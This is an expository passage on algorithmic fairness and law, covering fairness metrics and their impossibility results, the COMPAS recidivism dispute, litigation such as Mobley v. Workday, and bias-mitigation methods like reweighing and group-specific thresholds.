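Precision describes decisions, whereas calibration describes the scores behind them. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, calls a score well calibrated if people with the same score are equally likely to have the outcome, whichever group they belong to:

P(Y = 1 | S = s, group A) = P(Y = 1 | S = s, group B), for every score s

Calibrated scores can still lead to unequal precision between groups. The earlier model with three scores (0.8, 0.5 and 0.1) was calibrated for both groups, but with a threshold of 0.4, its precision is 67% for group A and 55% for group B, because a larger share of the people selected from group A have a score of 0.8.

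Calibration also does not prevent deliberate discrimination. Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, imagine an official who wants to release every white defendant. In both racial groups, 20% of defendants would reoffend. The official uses criminal records to give Black defendants risk scores of 10%, 20% or 40%, but ignores white defendants' records and gives them all 20%. The official then detains anyone with a score above 30%, so only Black defendants go to jail, even though the scores are calibrated and the threshold is the same for everyone.

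### Fairness to individuals

An employer could equalise selection rates by choosing qualified people from one group and picking names at random from the other. Cynthia Dwork and colleagues tried to rule out such solutions in *Fairness Through Awareness* by requiring similar treatment for similar people. If M(x) is applicant x's chance of selection, and d(x, y) measures how much applicants x and y differ in ways relevant to the job, individual fairness requires:

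|M(x) − M(y)| ≤ d(x, y)

Two applicants who differ by 0.1 may therefore have chances that differ by at most 10 percentage points. A strict threshold breaks this rule, because two almost identical people on either side of it have chances of 0 and 1. The harder problem is choosing d. Somebody has to decide how much a two-year employment gap should count, for example, because the formula does not specify it.

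Matt Kusner and colleagues proposed another individual measure, counterfactual fairness, in 2017. A decision is fair in this sense if the same person would have been just as likely to receive it as a member of the other group. For a person with features x and group g, let D_A and D_B be the decisions the person would have received as a member of group A and of group B:

P(D_A = 1 | x, g) = P(D_B = 1 | x, g)

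This measure is more demanding than the paired tests of language models, which changed a name and left the rest of the CV alone. If people in group B get weaker references because employers give them shorter jobs, the imagined member of group A would have a better reference as well as a different name. The measure therefore requires a causal model of how group membership affects everything else. *Formalising Anti-Discrimination Law* objects that fairness research often assumes this causal structure is known, when it rarely is.

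### Why the measures conflict

Chouldechova showed that precision, the two error rates and the base rate are tied together by arithmetic. In a group of n people with base rate p, there are pn qualified people, and the model selects TPR × pn of them, where TPR is the true positive rate. For every qualified person it selects, it also selects (1 − precision) / precision unqualified ones. Multiplying these two quantities gives the number of false positives. Dividing that by the (1 − p)n unqualified people in the group gives the false positive rate (FPR):

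FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − precision)/precision × TPR

The false positive rate is 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20 for group A and 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.05 for group B. Precision and the true positive rate are the same in both groups, so the false positive rate is four times as high in group A only because the first term, the odds of being qualified, is four times as high.

The employer could raise group B's false positive rate to 20%, matching group A's, by selecting 160 unqualified people from group B instead of 40. If it still selects 160 qualified ones, group B's precision falls from 80% to 50%. Alternatively, it could lower group A's false positive rate to 5%, matching group B's, and keep precision at 80%. By the formula, group A's true positive rate must then fall to 20%, so the employer rejects 400 of the group's 500 qualified members. When base rates differ, a model that selects any qualified people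 can equalise all three measures only if it selects no unqualified people.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related theorem about scores, which does not depend on a threshold. They set three conditions:

1. The scores are calibrated within each group, so that 80% of the people who score 0.8 are qualified.
2. Qualified people have the same average score in both groups.
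3. Unqualified people have the same average score in both groups.

A model can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or if the groups have equal base rates. The reason is that calibrated scores in a group must add up to the number of qualified people. If y is the average score of the qualified and x that of the unqualified, then:

py + (1 − p)x = p, which means x = p/(1 − p) × (1 − y)

The second and third conditions require x and y to be the same in both groups. If p differs between the groups, the equation can hold for both only when prediction is perfect, with x equal to 0 and y equal to 1. In the three-score model, for example, the scores are calibrated, but qualified people score 0.67 on average in group A and 0.39 in group B.

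If base rates are equal, a model can satisfy all the conditions by giving everybody the same score, but it would be useless for choosing between people. Even nearly meeting the conditions requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal base rates. The theorem also covers scores that people assign, so replacing the software with a human assessor would not remove the conflict.

### The COMPAS dispute

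These results explained a public argument that had begun in May 2016, when the non-profit newsroom ProPublica reported that software used in American courts was biased against Black people. The software, COMPAS, scores a defendant's risk of reoffending from 1 to 10, using more than 100 factors that do not include race. Broward County, Florida, used it mainly in deciding whom to release before trial.

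According to ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, reporters obtained scores from 2013 and 2014 and searched public records for new arrests within two years, which they counted as reoffending. COMPAS labels scores of 1 to 4 low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. The reporters treated both medium and high scores as "higher risk".

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
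| Number in the analysis | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Share who reoffended (base rate) | 51% | 39% |
| Share with a higher-risk label | 59% | 35% |
| Higher-risk label among those who did not reoffend (false positive rate) | 45% | 23% |
| Low-risk label among those who reoffended (false negative rate) | 28% | 48% |
| Reoffended among those with a higher-risk label (precision) | 63% | 59% |

A "positive" here is a higher-risk label, which is bad for the defendant. COMPAS gave one to 805 of the 1,795 Black defendants who did not reoffend (45%) and to 349 of the 1,488 white defendants who did not (23%). It made the opposite mistake more often for white defendants, giving a low-risk label to nearly half of those who reoffended.

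Northpointe, the company that sold COMPAS, replied with a 37-page report. Equivant's *Response to ProPublica*, published under the company's later name, says that ProPublica's statistics ignored the groups' different base rates. Northpointe preferred to measure precision, which was similar for both groups. It called the unequal errors "a natural consequence of using unbiased scoring rules" for groups with different distributions of scores. The scores were also close to calibrated. According to Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 60% of white defendants and 61% of Black defendants with a score of seven reoffended.

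Each side was right by its own measure, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) also concludes. Chouldechova's formula shows that the higher base rate alone would have raised the false positive rate for Black defendants from 23% to 38% if COMPAS had had the same precision and true positive rate for them as for white defendants. The rest of the gap in false positive rates arose because COMPAS gave a higher-risk label to a larger share of Black reoffenders than of white ones.

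ProPublica stood by its findings and quoted the statistician Andrew Gelman, who said that the same score could be unbiased from a sentencing judge's perspective and biased from a defendant's. The judge wants to know how often people with a certain label reoffend, while a defendant who will not reoffend wants to know the chance of getting that label anyway.

A high-risk label can affect punishment. Chouldechova considers a policy that gives the maximum sentence to people with a high-risk label and the minimum to everyone else. If sentences ranged from 0 to 12 months, then under the COMPAS error rates, Black defendants who did not reoffend would receive sentences 2.6 months longer on average than white defendants who did not reoffend.

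Northpointe also objected to combining medium and high scores. ProPublica answered in its *Technical Response to Northpointe* that the disparity was larger when only high scores counted: among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were three times as likely as white ones to receive a high score. ProPublica also found that Black defendants were 45% more likely to get a higher score after controlling for reoffending, criminal history, age and sex. This second answer is weaker because COMPAS uses many more factors than the analysis controlled for, and these could account for some of the difference without any bias in how the software weighed them.

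*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found an error in how the two-year sample was assembled, which neither side had noticed at the time. The error inflated the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. It affected precision but had little effect on the false positive and false negative rates, so ProPublica's main finding still held.

Northpointe's own measure also shows that the scores overstate women's risk. ProPublica found that 47.5% of women with a high-risk label reoffended within two years, compared with 61.2% of men. Northpointe offered a separate test for women, but Broward County did not use it.

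### What do unequal error rates show?

Corbett-Davies and colleagues object that error rates depend on how risk is spread within each group, as well as on how a decision-maker treats the group. Suppose a court knows every defendant's exact risk and detains anyone whose risk is at least 50%. Two groups of 1,000 defendants have the same average risk of 30%. In the first group, 500 people have a risk of 20% and 500 have a risk of 40%, so the court detains nobody. In the second, 600 have a risk of 10% and 400 have a risk of 60%, so the court detains 400 people, of whom 160 would not have reoffended. The false positive rates are 0% and 23%, even though the groups have the same base rate and the court applies the same threshold to equally accurate scores.

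The gap in Broward County is not unique to COMPAS. Corbett-Davies and colleagues trained their own model on the county's data without using race, and applied the same threshold to all defendants, set to detain 30% of them. Among defendants who did not go on to commit a violent crime, this threshold would have detained 32% of Black defendants and 14% of white defendants.

False positive rates can also improve for bad reasons. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* describes a hypothetical case in which prosecutors start charging many more Black people with minor drug offences. If ProPublica's sample had included 1,000 more such people, all with low scores and none reoffending, the false positive rate for Black defendants would have fallen from 45% to 29%. Nobody wrongly labelled high risk would have benefited, and 1,000 more people would have faced charges. In another test, the false positive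 rates became equal only when the researchers discarded so much information about Black defendants that those defendants' scores were barely better than chance.

These examples show that a gap in error rates does not prove discrimination. Corbett-Davies and colleagues prefer to treat people with the same estimated risk alike, but this works only if the estimates are sound. Chouldechova points out that nobody observes reoffending directly. According to FBI figures for 2015, police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes, so many people who appear not to have reoffended may have done so. Scores that seem calibrated against arrests will overstate the risk of any group whose offenders the police catch more often. Precision would be misleading too, which weakens Northpointe's defence as well as ProPublica's criticism.

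### Which measure fits the law?

The relevant measure depends on the type of claim and the stage of the case. Claims of disparate impact and indirect discrimination usually begin with selection rates or similar shares, as in *Seymour-Smith*. Precision is more relevant when the employer tries to justify the model. Direct discrimination is closer to counterfactual fairness, because the court must decide whether the same person would have received the same decision without the protected characteristic. Courts decide this from the evidence in each case and do not require a formal causal model.

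No general rule requires equal error rates, but regulators have acted on unequal ones. In one case that Chien and colleagues collected, the Federal Trade Commission took action against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, whose face-recognition system allegedly mistook customers for shoplifters. False matches were especially likely for Black, Latino, Asian and female customers. Selection rates would have been a poor measure of the harm, because it fell on people whom the system wrongly identified.

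In *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020), the legal scholar Deborah Hellman gives a more general argument for looking at errors. She argues that fairness mainly concerns how we act towards people, whereas equal precision means that a score justifies the same belief about people in either group. Her measure is the ratio of false positives to false negatives in each group. For COMPAS it was 1.5 for Black defendants and 0.8 for white ones, so the software tended to err against Black defendants and in favour of white ones. In the hiring example the ratio is 1 in both groups. Hellman regards an unequal ratio as a reason to suspect unfairness, not as unfairness in itself. This caution is necessary because the ratio also depends on base rates and the spread of risk.

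Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell start from selection rates instead. In *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (2021), they propose a measure called conditional demographic disparity, which they argue best fits the Court of Justice's approach to comparing groups. It compares a group's share of the people rejected with its share of the people selected, among applicants who are alike in some legitimate respect. In the hiring example, before applicants are limited to those who are alike, group B makes up 62% of those rejected and 29% of those selected, which is a large disparity.

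Now suppose that the job calls for a licence, which 600 people in group A and 200 in group B hold.

| | Group A selected | Group B selected |
|---|---|---|
| With a licence | 480 of 600 (80%) | 160 of 200 (80%) |
| Without a licence | 20 of 400 (5%) | 40 of 800 (5%) |

The totals are still 500 and 200, but the disparity disappears once the comparison takes the licence into account. Group B makes up 25% of both the selected and the rejected licence holders. This clears the employer only if the licence is a legitimate requirement. Corbett-Davies and colleagues point out that the condition imposes no constraint if a decision-maker may treat every feature as legitimate. Wachter and colleagues leave judges to decide which features are legitimate, and offer their measure as evidence for a court to interpret.

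Holli Sargeant and Måns Magnusson argue in *Formalising Anti-Discrimination Law* that a disparity has little legal weight without an account of legitimate differences between the groups. Their measure, conditional estimation parity, is the formula behind their proposal, mentioned earlier, to minimise disparities that come from estimation error. If ε is a person's predicted probability minus the true one, the average error should not depend on the protected characteristic among people with the same legitimate features:

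E[ε | legitimate features, group] = E[ε | legitimate features]

When biased supervisors caused a model to score some members of group B at 0.48 instead of 0.80, the error was −0.32 for them and zero for similar people in group A, so the model would fail. Nobody can observe a true probability, but in the Finnish credit case the tribunal found no acceptable reason for treating Finnish and Swedish speakers differently, so Sargeant and Magnusson count the whole difference between the two groups' scores as error.

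Nachbar (2021) goes further in *Algorithmic Fairness, Algorithmic Discrimination* and calls unequal outcomes generally irrelevant in law. He argues that discrimination law limits what decision-makers may do and does not give them a quantity to maximise, which is a good reason not to treat any of these formulas as a legal standard. But he also says that virtually every discrimination law requires an inquiry into purpose. That is hard to reconcile with *Griggs*, where the employer lost without any finding of discriminatory intent.

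Wachter and colleagues' measure fits the first stage of an indirect discrimination claim better than Sargeant and Magnusson's. Under *Essop*, claimants do not have to explain the disadvantage. Requiring them to separate true differences from the model's errors at that stage would restore much of the burden the court removed, and the company usually holds the data they would need. Estimation error is more useful at the justification stage, where the company has to defend its model.

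## How is algorithmic discrimination proved, and who is liable?

A rejected applicant who suspects discrimination usually knows only the result of their own application. To win a disparate impact claim, they must find out that an algorithm assessed them, obtain other people's results, group those results by protected characteristic, and link any gap between the groups to a practice for which the defendant is responsible.

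Chien and colleagues studied 15 US legal actions and identified five problems that need more research: finding equally accurate models with smaller disparities, tracing bias from one score into another, measuring disparate impact, investigating with incomplete information, and handling missing data on protected characteristics. Several of the actions ended in settlements, which left the legal questions open.

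### Finding out about the algorithm

Many applicants never learn that software processed their application. Kim and Eisler (2026) point out in *Disparate (Algorithmic) Advantage* that even those who suspect it cannot see which tool did what when one program reads CVs and another scores them. Knowing the supplier's name may not help either, because an employer may use the supplier's other software but not its screening tool. CPA Practice Advisor's *AI Weeds Out Older and Minority Job Applicants, Lawsuit Against Workday Claims* reports that parts of the University of Maryland system use Workday for human resources but not its AI screening feature.

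An applicant can occasionally test for discrimination by applying twice. According to the EEOC's complaint against iTutor, one applicant whom the software had rejected reapplied with a later date of birth and got an interview. The company settled for $365,000. The test worked because the software had a fixed age limit. Two applications would reveal little about a model that slightly lowers older people's scores.

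In January 2026, job applicants sued the hiring platform Eightfold AI, seeking to force disclosure through credit-reporting law. They allege that Eightfold collected personal information from unverified sources and used it, without their knowledge or consent, to rank candidates by "likelihood of success" (HR Dive, 2026). According to *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (Mills, 2026), the case, *Kistler v. Eightfold AI*, tests whether such scores are consumer reports under the Fair Credit Reporting Act. If they are, Eightfold would have to show applicants their files and investigate errors, and employers would have to give applicants a copy of the report before rejecting them because of it. The plaintiffs do not need to prove discrimination, but these disclosures could help other applicants discover it.

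### Getting other people's results

A long run of rejections is weak evidence of discrimination by itself. Columbus' BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026) reports the plaintiffs' figures that more than 356 million applications and 27 million job offers passed through Workday's recruiting software in 2024, or about one offer for every 13 applications. If every application had the same independent chance of success, about one in 2,700 people who applied 100 times would receive no offers. Among a million such applicants, that would be about 375 people. Real chances also depend on qualifications, so a claimant needs results for many people.

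Mortgage applicants are unusually well placed to find evidence of discrimination, because federal law makes lenders report data on their decisions. Borrowers who sued Navy Federal Credit Union in 2023 could cite a regulator's research on those data. Regulators can also demand records. When customers complained that the Apple Card discriminated against women, New York's financial regulator obtained the factors behind each complainant's credit decision and used regression analysis to compare applicants with similar finances. It found no unlawful discrimination.

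Private claimants depend on discovery, the stage of a lawsuit when each side must hand over relevant evidence. Chien and colleagues warn that companies often supply incomplete or inconsistent information, because they kept poor records or want to withhold it. Most methods for measuring fairness assume access to the complete training data, but an investigator may have to reconstruct an old version of a model from fragments of code and deployment logs.

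### Estimating race from a name and an address

Complete records of decisions may still omit race. In 2007, Allstate settled a case over claims that its credit-based pricing overcharged minority customers. The company had no record of its policyholders' race, so nobody could send notice only to the customers the case concerned.

Investigators often fill this gap with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which combines census data on surnames and neighbourhoods:

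P(race | surname, place) = P(race | surname) × P(place | race) / the sum of the same product for every race

Suppose that 40% of people with a certain surname are Black and 60% are white. A neighbourhood contains 3 in every 10,000 of the country's Black residents and 1 in every 10,000 of its white residents. The estimated probability that a resident with that surname is Black is:

(0.4 × 3) / (0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 1) = 67%

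The calculation assumes that surname is unrelated to neighbourhood among people of the same race. It can also distort the disparity an investigator wants to measure. In the hypothetical hiring example, the employer selects 50% of group A and 20% of group B. Suppose an investigator's estimates assign 80% of each group's members to the correct group.

| | Group A's selection rate | Group B's selection rate |
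|---|---|---|
| True groups | 50% | 20% |
| Estimated groups, with errors unrelated to the decisions | 44% | 26% |
| Estimated groups, with errors that follow neighbourhood | 60% | 10% |

Random errors mix the two groups and shrink the measured gap from 30 points to 18. The last row shows a case where the model selects 60% of people in neighbourhoods where most residents belong to group A and 10% of people elsewhere, and the investigator guesses each person's group from neighbourhood alone. The measured gap then grows to 50 points, because address affects both the guessed group and the decision. A claimant who relies on such estimates can therefore overstate or understate discrimination, and should check them against a sample of people who have stated their own race.

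Despite these errors, the US government has accepted the method in at least one settlement. In 2022, Meta agreed to reduce differences between the people eligible to see a housing advertisement and those who saw it, and to estimate race with a privacy-enhanced version of BISG. BISG does not estimate age or disability, which are central to the case against Workday.

### Is Workday responsible for employers' rejections?

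When Derek Mobley sued Workday in February 2023, he had to explain why a software company should be liable for hiring at other firms. Federal employment discrimination laws apply to employers, but they define "employer" to include an employer's agents. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin allowed the disparate impact claims to proceed on the theory that Workday was an agent, because its customers had allegedly delegated part of hiring to its software. She rejected the claim of intentional discrimination.

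Under the agent theory, a supplier's liability depends on what its software does. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) repeats Lin's example of an employer that uses a spreadsheet to sort applicants by age and refuses to interview the older ones. The spreadsheet's supplier would not be liable. Mobley, by contrast, alleged that Workday's tools took part in the decision by recommending some candidates and rejecting others. According to Bloomberg Law's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025), the EEOC supported him at that stage, citing guidance on AI that it later deleted.

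On 16 May 2025 Lin gave preliminary approval for a nationwide collective action on the age claim. This allowed Mobley to notify other applicants aged 40 or over, who could then choose to join. To belong, an applicant had to meet three conditions:

1. Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened the application.
2. The result was not a recommendation to hire.
3. Workday passed that result to the employer or rejected the application automatically.

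One of the tools, Candidate Skills Match, compares an applicant's skills with the job posting and reports a match such as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Lin left the parties to work out whether a match below "strong" counted as a refusal to recommend.

Workday argued that customers could switch its features on or off and that the effects would vary between employers. Lin answered that the recommendation system was a "unified policy", so its overall effect on older applicants was a question common to them all. In *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011), by contrast, the Supreme Court had refused to let about 1.5 million women sue together, because thousands of managers had made their own decisions. Workday also objected that the collective could include hundreds of millions of people, since employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software during the period. Lin found that the scale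 of the alleged discrimination did not justify keeping applicants uninformed. At this stage the plaintiffs needed only plausible allegations, and Workday could challenge the collective again once both sides had gathered evidence.

### The 2026 rulings

On 6 March 2026 Lin held that job applicants can bring disparate impact claims under the federal age law, disagreeing with the two appeals courts mentioned earlier. Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* reports that in July she refused to let Workday appeal that ruling immediately. So an appeals court could still end the age claim after years of litigation.

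The plaintiffs had less success in obtaining evidence. Maatman, Brown and Underwood's *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* describes a decision of 29 May by another judge, Laurel Beeler. She ruled that Workday did not have to hand over its bias-testing data, because its lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice. Workday could advertise that it tested for bias without losing this protection. Beeler also refused to make Workday produce its customers' applicant data, which she found it did not control. But she ordered it to produce reports on the make-up of its own workforce, because it uses the same tools to hire.

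For this reason, the law firm where Maatman and colleagues work advises companies to put lawyers in charge of bias testing. That may encourage some companies to test, but it also lets them conceal what they find.

On 22 June Lin allowed claims under California's employment discrimination law. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, explain that under a 2023 decision of the state's supreme court, an employer's agent can be directly liable for its own conduct. The plaintiffs therefore do not have to base Workday's liability on that of each customer. People living outside California may also be able to rely on the law, because Workday allegedly designs and runs the tools from its headquarters there. Lin also let one plaintiff argue that the software inferred health problems from medical leave and patterns of treatment and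 recovery. She struck out the claim that Workday was liable as an employer for screening its own applicants, because the plaintiffs had added it without permission.

The plaintiffs' own lawyers had caused some of their problems. In January Lin said the evidence suggested that the lawyers had been "asleep at the wheel". A week before a deadline, they had asked for six more months and blamed late or incomplete data from Workday, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *Lawyers in Workday AI Bias Suit Defend Delays, Seek Co-Counsel* (2026) reports that the lawyers disputed the criticism and said the AARP Foundation, the charitable arm of a large organisation for older Americans, might join them.

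### The dispute over evidence

On 14 September the plaintiffs asked Lin to certify the case as a class action. They allege that Workday trained its tools on information about employers' existing workers, which would tend to make the tools reproduce the make-up of those workforces. They also point out that some rejections arrived within hours, and that Mobley's CV names Morehouse College, a historically Black college, which could have indicated his race. Workday denies that its tools learn this way. It says they assess qualifications and its customers decide whom to reject.

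Workday replied with two filings on 10 November. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that one opposes the proposed race, sex, age and disability classes. The other asks Lin to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people have joined. Workday says there is no evidence that its AI assessed the overwhelming majority of those people. It also says that the three disputed features came from two companies, which trained them on different data, and that each customer configures them.

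Its strongest points concern age and causation. The data from discovery contain no ages, so the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age. The expert also declined to give an opinion on causation. Without such evidence, the plaintiffs cannot show that the tools harmed older applicants. But the missing data are not entirely their fault. In 2025 Lin had expected graduation years to stand in for age, and noted that Workday's contracts let it release customers' data under a court order. A year later Beeler held that this clause did not give Workday control of the data. Some employers that received demands from the plaintiffs had told them to ask Workday instead.

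Workday also compares 112 employers that switched on a disputed feature with nearly 500 that did not. The plaintiffs' declarations describe rejection or silence from both groups. This comparison is much weaker evidence, because most job applications fail anyway. A better test would compare older and younger applicants within each group. Suppose that employers using the feature made offers to 6% of older applicants and 8% of younger ones, while the others made offers to 7.5% and 8%. The gap would be 1.5 points wider where the feature was on, which would be some evidence of its effect if the employers were otherwise similar. But this test requires data on applicants' ages.

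Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. If Workday wins, applicants can still sue individually, but few could afford the experts they would need.

### Settlements over rent and student loans

Claimants have had more success against SafeRent, a tenant-screening company whose scores landlords used to choose tenants. Mary Louis and other applicants in Massachusetts sued the company. Many of them had government housing vouchers, which cover much of the rent. They argued that SafeRent's reliance on credit history disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants and ignored the reliable income from vouchers. In 2023 a federal judge let the housing discrimination claim proceed against SafeRent even though it was not the landlord. The company settled in 2024 for $2.28 million and agreed to change how it assessed voucher holders.

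Chien and colleagues use the case to illustrate "cascading" bias. Past discrimination in lending can lower a person's credit score, which lowers their tenant score. An investigator who examines only the tenant score formula may therefore miss where the disparity began. They found no established method for measuring how bias builds up across such a chain.

The Massachusetts attorney general reached a $2.5 million settlement with the student lender Earnest in July 2025. The state alleged that Earnest's model used the average loan default rate at an applicant's college, which disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants. It also alleged that Earnest had not tested its models for disparate impact and had automatically refused applicants who lacked at least a green card. Earnest agreed to introduce testing and other controls. The federal government had already begun to abandon disparate impact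 by then. The attorney general could investigate the lender without relying on borrowers to find the pattern.

### What can a European claimant find out?

EU discrimination law shifts the burden of proof to the company once the claimant establishes facts from which a court may presume discrimination. The company must then prove that it did not discriminate. In *Danfoss* (1989), the Court of Justice considered a Danish pay system that employees could not understand. It held that if a woman showed that women earned less than men on average, across a relatively large number of employees, the employer had to prove that the system was not discriminatory. The same reasoning could apply to a scoring model that people cannot understand, but the claimant would still need the averages for each group.

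In *Meister* (2012), a German company twice refused to interview Galina Meister, a qualified engineer of Russian origin, for the same job, and would not tell her whether it had hired someone else. The Court held that EU equality law did not entitle rejected applicants to this information, but that a refusal to disclose any information could help to establish a presumption of discrimination. A national court could also consider that her qualifications matched the job. An employer that refuses to disclose any information about its screening software risks the same presumption.

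Data protection law gives people a firmer right to information. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, someone subject to certain fully automated decisions can request "meaningful information about the logic involved". In 2023 the Court of Justice held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. It rejected the argument of the German credit agency SCHUFA that it only supplied scores and the banks made the decisions. A claimant can therefore request the information from the company that produced the score, which may know far more about it than the bank does.

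In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company had refused someone a contract worth €10 a month after an automated credit check. The Court held that the scoring company had to explain, in terms the person could understand, how it had used their data to reach the result. A complex formula would not be enough, but saying how different data would have changed the result might be. If a company claims that the information is a trade secret, it must give the information to a court or regulator, which decides how much the person may see.

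Such an explanation could show that a different postcode would have raised the claimant's score, which might help them identify a proxy, but it would not show how many people from each ethnic group the company rejected. European claimants are therefore more likely to learn how a model treated them than how it treated their group. The right to an explanation may also not apply if a recruiter looks at a score but gives it little weight.

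### Does opacity defeat discrimination claims?

Many legal scholars think that algorithms make discrimination harder to prove. Ifeoma Ajunwa, for example, argued in 2021 that opaque systems and trade secrets obstruct disparate impact claims. Kim and Eisler think that algorithms make discrimination easier to prove. A model applies the same criteria to everyone, whereas a manager may judge identical CVs differently from one day to the next. An investigator can also rerun a model with different inputs, but nobody can rerun a manager's decision with the applicant's race changed. The investigator can measure a disparity from the model's inputs and decisions without understanding how the model works.

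Kim and Eisler accept that a language model's answers can vary, but cite a study that found consistent racial and gender disparities when such models repeatedly assessed about 361,000 CVs. They also argue that opacity hurts the defendant, because a company that cannot explain its model will struggle to prove that the model is necessary for the job.

They are right about an investigator who has both the model and the data. Their description of an algorithm as a single process fits Workday less well, because Workday's features have different origins and settings. The argument about justification also depends on what courts demand. If a court accepts accurate predictions as sufficient justification, a company can defend a model it does not understand.

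Kim and Eisler acknowledge that claimants rarely get the information they need, and propose three ways to supply it. Testers could submit pairs of fictitious applications, as they have long done to expose discrimination by landlords. Companies could report the totals of their decisions for each protected group. Regulators could gain a right to those totals without seeing the code. Reporting would help most with disparate impact claims, because paired tests can miss proxies such as postcodes. The Workday case supports their diagnosis, since the plaintiffs lack applicants' ages and the company's own test results, which they would need even if they could read all the code.

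### Dividing fault between developer and deployer

If a claimant proves discrimination, the possible defendants are the developer that built the system and the deployer that used it. Each can blame the other. Workday, which develops hiring software, says employers make the decisions, while an employer may say it relied on a score it could not check.

Colorado addressed this problem when it rewrote its AI law in 2026, adopting a rule that divides fault between developer and deployer. Suppose an employer wrongly rejected applicants because its model had learned from biased supervisors' ratings, as in the earlier example. If the developer had chosen those ratings as labels without checking them, much of the fault would be the developer's. If the employer had supplied the ratings and knew they were unreliable, its share would be larger. If damages were $100,000 and the developer was found 70%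 at fault, the developer's share would be $70,000 and the employer's $30,000.

The claimant must still prove discrimination when fault is divided between a developer and a deployer. Dividing fault may help with the evidence, though, because each party that wants a smaller share has reason to disclose who chose the labels, who set the threshold and who knew about the disparity.

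## Can a model be made less discriminatory, and at what cost?

Developers can usually narrow the gap between two groups by changing the training data, the training procedure or the way scores become decisions. Some corrections reduce accuracy very little, while others cause qualified people to be rejected without helping anyone. Developers can also train many models and choose one with a smaller gap. None of these methods fixes a poorly chosen prediction target or incorrect labels.

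### Before training: reweighing

Faisal Kamiran and Toon Calders developed a method called reweighing, which makes some people in the training data count more than others. Each person's weight is:

weight = P(group) × P(label) / P(group, label)

The numerator is the share of people who would have that combination of group and label if the two were unrelated, and the denominator is the share who actually have it. In the hypothetical hiring example, half of the 2,000 applicants belong to group A and 35% of all applicants are qualified. If group and qualification were unrelated, 17.5% of applicants would be qualified members of group A. The actual share is 25%, so each qualified member of group A gets a weight of 0.175 / 0.25 = 0.7.

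| | People | Weight | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, qualified | 500 | 0.7 | 350 |
| Group A, unqualified | 500 | 1.3 | 650 |
| Group B, qualified | 200 | 1.75 | 350 |
| Group B, unqualified | 800 | 0.8125 | 650 |

Both groups now have a weighted base rate of 35%. During training, a mistake about a qualified member of group B counts two and a half times as much as one about a qualified member of group A.

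How much reweighing changes decisions depends on the features. In the earlier example with postcodes and references, the employer used a model that ignored group membership and selected 450 people from group A and 26 from group B. After reweighing, postcode no longer predicts the label, so everyone with a good reference scores 0.83 wherever they live, and the employer selects 500 and 260. Pope and Sydnor's averaging method produced the same selections. The remaining gap comes from references, which keep their full weight because they depend on whether a person is qualified. The new score is too low for people with good references in group A, 90% of whom are qualified, and too high for those in group B, where the figure is 69%.

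Equalising base rates in the training data does not guarantee that a model will treat groups equally. In *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, Narla (2026) cites a study by Sariola and colleagues in which resampling hiring data to equalise base rates appeared to achieve parity on the usual measures. When the researchers used data from an audit study instead, a disparity of about 10% remained.

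### During training: putting a price on the gap

Alekh Agarwal and colleagues proposed a method in 2018 that looks for the most accurate model whose disparity stays below a chosen limit, ε. For selection rates, the problem is:

minimise the error rate, subject to |selection rate of A − selection rate of B| ≤ ε

Ordinary training software cannot handle such a constraint directly. Agarwal and colleagues therefore reduce the problem to a series of ordinary ones:

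1. Train a model and measure the gap.
2. If the gap is too large, add a price, λ, to selecting anyone from the group with the higher rate, and subtract it for the other group.
3. Retrain the model with these prices included in the cost of each decision.
4. Adjust the price and repeat until further rounds bring little improvement. The final result is a random mixture of the models from the different rounds.

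If both kinds of mistake carry a penalty of 1, the groups are equally large and the model uses group membership, the employer should select members of group A who score above (1 + λ)/2 and those of group B who score above (1 − λ)/2. If λ is 0.1, the thresholds are 0.55 and 0.45. The finished model can instead leave out group membership, but it must then narrow the gap by changing the weights on other features, some of which may be proxies for group membership.

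This approach can balance accuracy and fairness during training, but the developer needs access to the training procedure. It can also reduce accuracy more than necessary. *Fairness-informed Pareto Optimization* (2026) finds that constraints of this kind often produce models that could still be improved for one group without harming another.

### After training: separate thresholds

An employer that buys its model can rarely retrain it. Moritz Hardt and colleagues showed in 2016 how to correct the decisions instead, by using a different threshold for each group.

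For example, with the earlier model's three scores (0.8, 0.5 and 0.1) and a threshold of 0.4 for everyone, the employer selects 94% of the qualified people in group A and 61% of those in group B. Raising group A's threshold to 0.75 lowers its true positive rate to 64%. Because the scores take only three values, no threshold gives exactly 61%, so the method closes the remaining gap by random selection. The employer could reject 19 of group A's 400 top scorers by lot, of whom about 15 would be qualified. Or it could keep group A's rate at 64% and select 60 of group B's lowest scorers by lot, of whom about six would be qualified.

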